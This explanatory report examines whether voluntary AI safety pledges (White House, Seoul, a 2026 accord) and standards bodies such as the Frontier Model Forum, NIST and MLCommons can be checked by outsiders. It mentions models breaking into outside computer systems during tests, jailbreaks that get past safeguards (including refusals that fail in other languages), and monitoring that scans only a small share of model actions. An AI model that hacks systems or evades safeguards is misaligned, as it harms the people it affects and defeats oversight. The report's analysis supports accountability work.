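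The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. The copy in AGORA lists 16 original signatories. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI and six organizations from outside the United States: Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), Zhipu.ai (China), and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates). Adobe, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability had signed the White House commitments but were not among the original Seoul signatories.

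More organisations joined later, bringing the total to 20. The UK government's page for the commitments records the additions in an update dated 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris.

The Seoul text names no drafter either, but part of it clearly comes from the White House commitments. Its signatories promise to implement "current best practices", and the list that follows repeats the eight commitments in the same order and in nearly the same words. In ten months, an American political pledge had become "best practice" for companies in Paris, Seoul and Beijing. Formal standards bodies spend years on consensus procedures before they give a text that status.

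The new material was a procedure for handling severe risks. First, a company assesses the risks of a frontier model, which the text defines as a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. It then sets thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and checks how close the model is to those thresholds. Next, it explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold. If no safeguards can keep it there, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

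Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could guide a person with no scientific training through making a known biological weapon. Its testers find that a new model can do this, so engineers add a filter to block such requests. The testers try again and get past the filter in one attempt out of fifty. Under the Seoul text, the company that set the threshold, designed the test and chose the filter also decides whether the remaining risk is below the threshold.

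The text gives outsiders a limited role. It recommends that companies set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including the government of the country where each company is headquartered, "as appropriate". It also recommends that they explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A definition adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. A framework that followed this advice closely would be much easier to check, but most of it is worded as "should" rather than "will".

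The promise not to deploy is the strongest in any of these texts, and it is hard to verify. A company would break it by releasing a model whose risks it had judged too high or had not judged honestly. The evidence would be in internal test results and meeting notes, so outsiders would not see a breach unless the company admitted to crossing its own threshold. Even a company that did cross it could reply that mitigations exist and that its engineers are still working on them.

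The signatories promised "public transparency" on how they implement the procedure. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company judges this for itself. It should still share more detail privately with trusted actors such as its home government, which could then check the claims without disclosing its findings.

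Another clause requires companies to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public help assess the companies' risks and adherence to their own frameworks. A company could satisfy it by publishing a sentence saying that it involves no outsiders.

Two clauses are much easier to check. Companies had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the summit in France, so anyone could check in February 2025 which signatories had published one. They also had to announce changes to their approach and give reasons. A company may therefore loosen its thresholds without breaking the commitment, as long as it does so publicly, and critics can then compare the new document with the old one.

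### Paris and New Delhi

The summits' focus had changed by the time the deadline arrived. France called its February 2025 event the AI Action Summit and co-chaired it with India. The main text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dealt mostly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and international cooperation. Dozens of countries endorsed it, including China, but the United States and the UK did not.

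Governments issued the Paris statement, and it included nothing comparable to the Seoul thresholds. For anyone checking company promises, the Paris summit mattered mainly because the Seoul frameworks were due by then.

India hosted the next summit in February 2026, where companies announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to use data on how people use AI to inform policy on matters such as jobs, and to better evaluate models in different languages and cultural settings. Multilingual evaluation can reveal severe risks as well as poor service, because a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Hindi.

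The New Delhi commitments, however, are closer to the White House clauses on research than to the Seoul deadline. "Strengthen" is a weak verb for a commitment, because a company that tests in 12 languages one year could keep its promise by testing in either 13 or 100 the next. To be checkable, the promise would need to name the languages, the tests and the publication date. The New Delhi commitments also include little about what a company must do when a test goes badly, which was the central question in Seoul.

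### The White House accord of September 2026

US policy moved away from safety testing and then partly returned to it. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. On 2 June 2026, he signed the order on voluntary pre-release vetting. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls this a "full circle". An earlier draft of the order would have asked companies for 90 days of access instead of a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

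That summer, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House, and they signed a joint text.

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives the document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but the administration calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, stress that here it means AI in general, not machines that outperform people at everything. Trump posted the original on his Truth Social account as two pages, one of them for signatures.

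Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump also signed. The White House's later statements list Musk's company as SpaceX instead of xAI, but the number of companies is still six.

Amazon and Microsoft signed both the 2023 White House list and the Seoul commitments, but not the accord. None of the foreign companies that signed in Seoul signed the accord either. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia have signed all three, and Nvidia joined the Seoul list late. No researcher or campaign group signed the accord, so it is an agreement between companies and a government.

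Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls must monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned (whether they pursue what their developers intend), during both training and deployment. They should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team must make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
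3. An independent external auditor or evaluator must assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors must oversee the people running the controls, receive reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

Large banks and listed companies use a similar arrangement for financial risk, with one group operating the controls, another checking them, and auditors reporting to a board committee. This gives bad news more than one way to reach the board. An engineer's manager might withhold a worrying test result, but the external auditor can still report it to directors.

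In both the second and third layers, the test is whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose its policy is to scan 1% of a model's actions for signs of hacking, and the scanner does exactly that. An auditor could truthfully report that the control operates as intended, although 99% of the actions go unscanned. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, the accord provides for an audit of compliance but not of adequacy.

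The first layer has a similar weakness. It calls for "robust" controls without defining the word. Its clause on hacking is more concrete, because victims can report a break-in, but the phrase "in unintended ways" again refers to the company's intentions.

The accord provides a way to fill these gaps. According to Mascellino, the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. If those standards specified how much to scan and what result counts as a failure, an auditor would have firmer criteria to apply. But the companies would be writing the criteria for their own audits, and the four layers give nobody else a vote. The layers also don't specify who chooses the auditor, how much the auditor can see, how often audits take place or whether anyone publishes the results.

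In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Trump also said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. If he is right, the external auditors will also struggle to examine them.

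Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution", while Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans.

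The government's independence from the companies is also open to question. The Straits Times reports that people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million. The donations don't show that money influenced the accord, but they give sceptics a reason to want someone other than the White House to confirm that companies are following it.

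### The task force and its deadlines

The September text had no dates. A task force that the government calls the Super Intelligence Force supplied them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and its vice-chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, at its first official meeting. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that it has 120 days to work out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI, a period that ends in mid-February 2027 if it began with that meeting. The members commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on three subjects:

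- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses
- control of models and accountability for them

The third subject is closest to the accord. An expert council could recommend what an audit should contain, and it has less reason than the companies to keep the requirements light. Trump had also said in September he was considering a separate 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he named no candidates.

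On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, and the White House published their deadlines that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
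| 31 December 2026 | Make public a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and review whether it is keeping to the accord |

As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that hired a firm on 30 December would fully meet the deadline for hiring one, even if the firm delivered its first report in 2029.

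It is also odd that companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will examine. An early start could help if auditors use January to criticise the draft standards. But an auditor who advises on a standard in January would partly be assessing their own work when they audit against it in June.

Some deadlines are also worded more firmly than others. The companies "committed" to having minimum standards by the end of January, but said only that they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The standards are "internal", so a company could have them in place without showing them to anyone, but the companies must announce the roadmap.

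The White House statement also describes the auditor's job differently. In September the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls work. In December, in wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the companies would form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model's behaviour every week is a different job from examining a company's controls once a year, and a contract for one may not cover the other. The contracts will determine which job the auditor does, but no clause requires the companies to publish them.

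### Which promises an outsider could check

The answers to the four questions from the start differ widely between clauses, even within the same text. "Not required" means that a company may let someone see the evidence or publish a finding, but can refuse without breaking its promise.

| Clause | Specific? | Leaves evidence? | Can someone independent see it? | Does the finding become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
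| White House 2023: publish a report on each significant new model in scope | Partly: "significant" is vague and there is no date | Yes: the report | Yes | Yes |
| White House 2023: limit access to unreleased weights to staff who need it | Mostly | Yes: access records | Not required | Not required |
| Seoul 2024: publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Yes | Yes: the framework | Yes | Yes |
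| Seoul 2024: do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | Partly: the company sets the threshold and judges the risk | Yes, if it records its assessments | Sometimes: it should share some details with trusted actors | Partly: it may withhold sensitive information |
| Accord, September 2026: have an external auditor assess whether controls work as intended | Partly: the company defines what it intends | Yes: the auditor's findings | Yes: the auditor | Not required |
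| Accord dates, December 2026: hire an external auditor by 31 December | Yes | Yes: a contract | Not required | Not required |
| Accord dates, December 2026: announce a roadmap for controls by 31 December | Yes | Yes: the roadmap | Yes | Yes |
| Accord dates, December 2026: aim for a board-committee meeting by 31 January | No: "aim" allows failure | Yes: minutes | Not required | Not required |

Only the Seoul framework and the December roadmap get four clear yeses, and both are promises to publish a document by a set date. The 2023 model reports come close. These promises are also the easiest to keep, since a weak framework or a vague roadmap still counts. The promises that would do most to prevent harm, such as guarding the weights or holding back a dangerous model, concern conduct inside the company that the public can't see.

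The texts have become easier to check in some ways since 2023. The first White House list contained no deadlines, the Seoul commitments had one, for the frameworks, and the December 2026 statement has five. The accord is the first of these texts to require every signatory to let an outsider assess its controls. In 2023 the independent experts' role was to test models, not to check whether the company kept its promises, and under the Seoul commitments a company could just explain that it had no outside assessors.

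Newer promises call for less public disclosure. The 2023 list called for a report on each major model, and the Seoul commitments called for public transparency with exceptions. Under the accord, the teams and auditors report to a committee of the company's board. An auditor in 2027 may learn much more about a company than any outsider could in 2023, but the public learns nothing new from the accord except the roadmap. The older promises still apply to the companies that made them, so signatories such as Google and OpenAI can't use the accord as a reason to stop publishing model reports.

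The accord covers only part of what companies promised in Seoul. The 2023 list mixed severe risks with bias, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content. The Seoul summit concentrated on severe risks, and the Paris and New Delhi summits on the spread and uses of AI. The accord returns to biological and chemical threats and hacking, and adds the risk that a model itself breaks into other systems. But it contains no thresholds, and its four layers omit the Seoul promise to hold back a model that the company cannot make safe enough. A company must fix any serious problem its auditor finds, though the accord does not require it to stop using the model in the meantime.

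### A limit on capability that outsiders could measure

A stopping rule would be easier to check if it were based on a number outsiders could measure. For example, companies could agree on a limit to how capable a model may become and promise not to pass it until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate.

Such an agreement needs a measure of ability that every company accepts. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. To calculate the perplexity, a tester takes the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually followed, multiplies them together, takes the *N*th root (where *N* is the number of words) and divides 1 by the result:

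perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*N*)

Suppose a passage has three words left and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had four equally likely words to choose from. A better model gives the right words higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. A capability limit would therefore be a minimum perplexity, and no company could go below it until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

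Perplexity is attractive to anyone who wants verifiable promises because it is a number, whereas the Seoul thresholds depend on each company's own account of what is intolerable. Two testers with the same model and the same passage should get the same result, which is rarely true when they test for hacking or weapons skills. The passage would have to be new, since a model that had memorised it would score too well. Testers would also need to calculate perplexity per character, because different models break text into different pieces.

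However, perplexity would be an imperfect measure of danger because it misses much of what makes a model capable. Two models might predict text equally well even though only one can plan and carry out a week of computer work, and that ability matters more for safety than predicting text does.

Companies could also game the measure. Under a cap, a company would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. This could take little effort, because the training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant can make it worse at predicting ordinary text. A tester would probably need the version from before that training, which companies seldom release, so even this simple measurement would require access inside the company.

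A cap might also change how companies train their models. They improve models partly by training them to predict text and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. A cap on prediction would restrict only the first method, giving companies a reason to rely more on the second. They could then keep making their models more capable while staying within the agreed limit.

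## Who may write, vote and pay in industry and open consortia

The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 agreed to meet and write safety standards together. Four of the six (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were already doing so in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that turns broad summit pledges into more detailed advice. In some other bodies, companies share the drafting with campaign groups and academics, while others let anyone with an email address propose a change. Each body's rules on membership, money and votes determine who controls the final wording and how much of the drafting an outsider can trace.

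### A forum run by the companies it advises

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum's four founders (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) in May 2024, the day before the Seoul commitments were announced. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, named the same six members in his testimony to Congress in June 2026 (Frontier Model Forum, *The AI Security Landscape*).

Only developers of "frontier" models can join the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Our mission* defines these as general-purpose models that outperform all models that have been widely used for at least 12 months, so a company can qualify without having the world's best model. A campaign group can't join, even if it has expertise in AI safety.

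The Frontier Model Forum also requires each member to publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, show that its safety reviews can delay a launch, and support outside research, according to its 2024 page *Membership*. Each member must promise to fund the Forum for at least three years.

That page gives no price, but the Forum's accounts are consistent with an annual fee of $500,000 per company. Siviq, a website that republishes the tax filings of US non-profits, shows that the Forum collected $2 million in membership dues in the year to June 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports revenue of $3 million for the following year. The Forum had four members for most of the first year and six in the second, so an equal fee would explain both totals, though members may pay different amounts.

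Each voting member appoints one director. Judging by their job titles, at least four of the six directors in the annual report work in policy or public affairs. The directors oversee the staff, but technical experts write most of the papers. The Forum began with very few staff, hiring Meserole in October 2023 and its second employee in March 2024, so it has depended on specialists employed by its members.

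The founders planned to give outsiders a formal role. In the launch announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to set up an advisory board with members from diverse backgrounds "over the coming months". A 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* still promised a global advisory board, but neither the current version nor the annual report mentions one.

### Bodies with wider membership

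The launch announcement also praised two older organisations, the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, as "valuable multi-stakeholder efforts".

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. It has since admitted universities, campaign groups and news organisations, and it publishes guidance on responsible AI. In October 2023 it released guidance for public comment on which safeguards suit a model, based on its abilities and how the developer releases it.

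MLCommons is an engineering consortium known for benchmarks that measure how fast computers train and run AI models. It now also produces AILuminate, a benchmark of how often chatbots give harmful answers. Chipmakers, cloud companies, AI developers and academics take part in the consortium.

OWASP, a security non-profit, is best known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. Its generative AI project publishes a similar list for software built on language models. Volunteers write the list, and companies can sponsor the project.

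NIST's Zero Drafts pilot, launched in March 2025, has no members. NIST staff gather suggestions from the public, write a draft standard and then hand it to a formal standards body.

| Body | Who may join | Who pays | Who votes or leads | Can outsiders submit text? | Are drafts and comments public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers of frontier models | Member companies, perhaps $500,000 a year each | One director per member; an executive director runs it | Sometimes, through workshops or by email | It mostly publishes finished papers |
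| Partnership on AI | Companies, non-profits, universities and media organisations | Companies and charitable foundations | A board with directors from companies and other groups | Sometimes, when it invites comments | Some drafts |
| MLCommons | Companies and academics | Mainly member companies | A board, with co-chairs for each working group | Yes, through working groups and open code | Code and sample prompts, but not the official test |
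| OWASP generative AI project | Anyone, free of charge | Sponsors and OWASP | Volunteer leads; contributors vote on what to list | Yes | Largely, through open online drafting |
| NIST Zero Drafts | No membership | US taxpayers | NIST staff | Yes, by email | Drafts are public; comments enter the public record |

These rules limit who can take part, but far fewer people may shape the text in practice. OWASP's project to write its first list of threats for language models in 2023 was open to anyone. Nearly 500 experts signed up, but only about 125 contributed actively. They described 43 possible threats and cut them to ten over several rounds of voting.

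Membership doesn't guarantee influence either. Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership on AI in 2020. It said that civil society's role there was shrinking, and that it had not seen the partnership change companies' attitudes or get them to consult campaign groups systematically. This is one dissatisfied member's account, but a mixed membership is supposed to give civil society this kind of influence over companies.

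### How the Forum wrote its advice on safety frameworks

All members of the Frontier Model Forum had signed the Seoul commitments, each promising to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. In August 2024 the Forum announced a project to find "common elements" of such frameworks, and ten weeks later, on 8 November, it published a short paper.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists three sources: the Seoul commitments, frameworks that members had already published, and "expert input". Few examples existed, and the paper cites only four, three from Forum members (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) and one from the start-up Magic. The paper describes its advice as a "preliminary consensus among member firms", so companies were largely turning their own practice into advice for the industry.

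The Frontier Model Forum does not identify the experts it consulted or say what they disagreed about. It has disclosed a little more about its method for a parallel series on safety tests, writing in its August update that the series drew on workshops and interviews with experts inside and outside the companies. However, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the first paper in that series, mentions only experts from the member firms.

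The frameworks paper recommends five components, which closely follow the Seoul procedure: identifying risks, setting thresholds, testing models against them, applying safeguards and overseeing the framework. Footnotes match each component to specific commitments. But the paper softens the important Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model that remains too risky. The company instead commits to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" until it has effective safeguards. A summary table in the paper recommends a promise to pause "development or deployment to the public".

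A company could follow that advice by keeping a dangerous model from customers while its own staff continued to use it. The company might even continue training the model. The Forum's paper is only advice, so it does not cancel what the Seoul signatories promised. But a company accused of breaking that promise could cite the paper as evidence of what the industry took the promise to mean.

The advice on compliance is also weak. The paper recommends that frameworks specify oversight mechanisms "as appropriate", and adds that they "may" list a company's commitments to ensure internal compliance. A company can therefore include all five components in its framework and disclose very little about how it makes its staff comply.

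The Frontier Model Forum published a paper on thresholds three days before the Paris summit. Between April and August 2025 it added four technical reports, on testing capabilities, setting thresholds, applying safeguards and using outside assessors. When it introduced that series, it invited researchers to contact it about improving how companies carry out their frameworks.

By February 2026, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum had published frameworks that covered advanced cyber threats, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). This is weak evidence that the Forum's advice caused companies to act, because three members had frameworks before the Forum wrote its paper and all six had promised in Seoul to publish one. The paper may have made the frameworks more alike, which would at least help outsiders compare them.

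Outsiders can compare the Seoul text, the Frontier Model Forum's paper and each company's framework line by line, but they cannot tell which company asked for which wording. The Forum lists finished papers in *Publications* without earlier drafts or the experts' comments, and in *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* it promises "careful review" before publication but no public comment period.

The Forum was more open with the framework for rating jailbreaks that it released in late 2026. A jailbreak is a repeatable technique for getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. The framework scores each one on how much capability it adds, how wide a range of tasks it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the framework to CVSS, the system security teams use to rate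 software flaws.

Anthropic, a member company, had worked on the same subject first. Mitchell (2026) reported in early July, in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, that the company had published its own draft and asked for criticism by email. The Frontier Model Forum invited comments on its version until 21 December 2026 in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, and will review them "in consultation with our members". Outsiders can therefore propose changes to a complete first version, while the companies help decide which to accept. The Forum hasn't promised to publish the comments.

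### How NIST drafted a standard for AI documentation

NIST's process for a text on public documentation took much longer. In March 2025 the agency began asking which AI topics most needed a standard. It offered four and, after public feedback, chose two, documenting AI and testing it. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, lists four sources of advice: emails, listening sessions hosted by outside organisations, a standards working group and NIST's own AI consortium.

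In September 2025 NIST published a detailed outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025), and took comments on it until 17 October. The planned standard would contain templates with fields where developers describe a model or the data used to build it. NIST particularly wanted advice on which fields to require, recommend or only suggest.

That choice affects whether outsiders can check a company's promise. Companies could choose their own format for the model reports they promised the White House in 2023. If a standard required a field for the languages in which a developer had tested its safeguards, anyone could see when a company had left it blank, and researchers could compare companies' answers. The completed field would not prove that an answer was true.

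NIST considered covering whole AI systems, which include a model and the software around it, but narrowed the topic to models and datasets before it wrote the outline. Many people wanted systems covered, but NIST decided that a standard for them would be premature because researchers and companies had less experience documenting them. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, responded to the outline by asking for more guidance on systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, but NIST kept the narrower scope.

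The omission matters for safety because developers often place safeguards outside the model. For example, a chatbot may rely on a separate filter to block questions about making weapons. Its developer could complete every required field about the model while telling the public little about the filter. NIST does say that documenting systems would be a natural later extension.

The agency released its first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), at the end of July 2026, sixteen months after launching the project. The catalogue entry names two authors, Amironesei and Dunietz. The public had about seven weeks to comment, until 16 September. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) notes that NIST may use later comments when it contributes to the formal standard.

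After another revision, which NIST said might be the last, the draft goes to INCITS/AI. This committee, led by the private sector, represents the United States in the international subcommittee that writes AI standards for ISO and the IEC. If INCITS/AI proposes the project and the subcommittee accepts it, the usual consensus procedure begins. NIST will then have no more influence than an ordinary contributor, and it expects the text to change.

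People who comment on the draft can influence the starting point for the standard, but they have no vote on the draft or the finished standard. NIST describes the drafts as "NIST proposals", and its staff decide what to accept. NIST publishes an outline and a draft, which commenters can compare, and submissions enter the public record. But NIST says only that submissions "may be subject to public disclosure" and does not promise to post them all online.

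### A benchmark that outsiders can partly rerun

MLCommons' AILuminate gives outsiders more to check because it includes software and test questions as well as a document. Version 1.0, from December 2024, covers 12 types of harm, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, hate speech and unreliable specialist advice. A tester sends a chatbot thousands of prompts, one at a time. Other AI models then classify each answer by whether it breaks the benchmark's rules.

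The grade depends on the share of answers that break the rules. MLCommons compares this failure rate with that of a reference system, which it builds from the results of relatively small models that anyone can download. If the reference system fails on 2% of prompts, the grades work out as follows:

| Grade | Rule | Failure rate if the reference fails 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
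| Very good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to just under 1% |
| Good | From half to one and a half times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | Above one and a half and up to three times the reference rate | Above 3% and up to 6% |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate | Above 6% |

Only the "excellent" grade has a fixed limit. The other grades are relative to the reference system, so a "good" chatbot may still give many dangerous answers if millions of people use it.

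MLCommons publishes the testing software and 1,200 sample prompts, and outsiders can use a freely available model to judge the answers. It keeps secret the 12,000 official prompts and the specially tuned set of models that judges the official test. The secrecy is justified because a developer that knew the prompts could train its chatbot to refuse those and little else.

An outsider can therefore run a similar test but can't confirm the official grade, partly because the public sample is small. Suppose a chatbot fails on 9 of the 1,200 public prompts, or 0.75%. Allowing for chance, its true failure rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 1.4%, so the grade could be "very good" or "good". The same failure rate on 12,000 prompts would narrow the range to about 0.6% to 0.9%, which is clearly "very good" in this example.

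Mistakes by the judging models can also change a grade. If they wrongly flag one in 100 harmless answers as harmful, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.75% will appear to fail about 1.7% of the time, and the reference system's apparent rate will rise from 2% to 3%. The chatbot's apparent rate is then more than half the reference rate, so its grade drops from "very good" to "good" even though its behavior hasn't changed. An outsider who uses a different judging model may get a different grade for this reason alone.

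MLCommons gets most of its funding from its members, which have included Google, Meta and Microsoft. This creates a conflict of interest, because companies help to pay for a benchmark that grades their own chatbots. There are some safeguards. Academics from Stanford and Eindhoven helped to lead the safety working group, and published rules for each grade make it harder to favour a sponsor quietly. MLCommons did not rate any of the chatbots it graded at launch "excellent".

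Of the five bodies, MLCommons goes furthest towards checking behaviour, because it tests named products and publishes the results. The Forum and NIST explain what a company should do or disclose, and leave others to check whether it does. MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark only tests how a chatbot answers isolated prompts, so a good grade doesn't show that a company guards its model weights, or that an AI agent working for several hours won't break into other people's computers.

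### What company money brings

Member companies can contribute information that nobody else has, such as which attacks recently got past a safeguard and which tests gave misleading results. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, some of which they could not safely discuss in a public comment. Members are also well placed to follow the standards they write, because their own engineers helped decide that the standards were practical.

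Sponsorship can also pay for outside research. The Forum's founding companies and several philanthropists created the AI Safety Fund, which awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant helped produce a 322-question test on practical laboratory work with viruses. Regulators and academics can use the test too, so it doesn't benefit only the companies that paid.

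The Meridian Institute, an independent body, first managed the fund. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over, so the companies' own association now manages grants to people who design tests for the companies' models. A researcher who hopes for another grant has some reason not to embarrass the companies behind it, much as auditors in Gujarat had reason to please the factories that hired them.

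The greatest risk is that companies use a forum to decide how much others may learn about them. In March 2025 the Forum proposed three levels of disclosure for biological safety tests: some results for the public, some for trusted experts only and some for nobody outside the company. The Forum describes the proposal as its members' preliminary thinking. Having levels is reasonable because publishing every result could help someone trying to make a weapon, but companies also avoid criticism when they disclose less. An outsider can't easily tell whether a particular wording protects the public or the companies.

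### Who uses an open process

Open contribution brings in people with different interests. The Center for Democracy & Technology sells no AI models, so it has less reason than a developer to worry about the cost or embarrassment of fuller documentation. Public drafts also let critics spot a missing subject before the text becomes a standard. The request for guidance on whole systems failed, but NIST had to explain its position in public.

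Commenting takes time, though, and a large company can pay someone to do it. To reduce the burden, NIST ranks its questions for reviewers who are short of time, accepts plain lists of concerns and lets other organisations collect opinions in listening sessions. Even so, a small charity must find someone who understands AI documentation and can spare several days to read a technical draft. It may also lack the inside knowledge to tell whether a proposed field would reveal anything important.

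The Forum also takes part in open processes. Its list of publications includes five responses to US government requests for comment between September 2024 and March 2026. It submitted one, on NIST's outline for a testing standard, on 12 September 2025, the last day for comments. The Forum says it does not lobby and aims to "inform and educate". Its members can still influence policy in at least three ways: writing their own advice, commenting through the Forum and commenting separately as companies.

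Companies can keep their influence in an open process, and a closed process can still produce sound advice. The Forum's closed process gave companies detailed guidance within weeks, when they had a deadline to meet, but also softened an important promise. NIST's open process took longer and left a clearer record, but NIST staff still chose the scope, and a different committee will control the final standard.

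Drafters could show who influenced a text by publishing every comment with their decision and reasons. Suppose they accept 30 of 60 suggestions from companies and 10 of 40 from campaign groups. The success rates would be 50% and 25%, but the difference would not prove bias, because the companies' suggestions might be better or ask for smaller changes. Readers would need to examine how each accepted suggestion changed the text, since changing one "must" to "may" can matter more than 30 corrections.

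## Who took part in formal standards bodies and the EU code of practice

NIST plans to submit its draft on AI documentation to formal standards bodies, where national delegations vote on the result. In Europe such bodies have unusual power, because companies can follow their standards to show that they comply with EU law. Campaigners have tried to count who writes these standards, and the European Commission has replied with figures that seem to contradict theirs.

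### How JTC 21 makes a harmonised standard

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in education, the workplace and the courts. Makers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data and keep humans in control, but the Act describes these duties only in general terms. Harmonised standards supply the detail. A company that follows one gains a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities treat its product as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. Most makers of high-risk systems may assess their own products, so they often use the standard to do it.

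CEN and CENELEC are private European standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies. In June 2021 they created a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21. In February 2026 the European Commission explained the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, with an annex by CEN and CENELEC:

1. The Commission requests a standard. Its first request on AI, in May 2023, covered ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It issued an amended version in 2025.
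2. Experts appointed by national standards bodies write drafts in JTC 21's working groups.
3. The national bodies open the finished draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone with an interest can comment.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and only then does the presumption of conformity apply.

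After publication, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference.

Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21 and advise on the law, but they do not draft or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail in the requirements and with how the standards fitted together. Their checklist covers whether a standard leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce its tests. A standard that passed both checks would be far easier to verify than most summit pledges.

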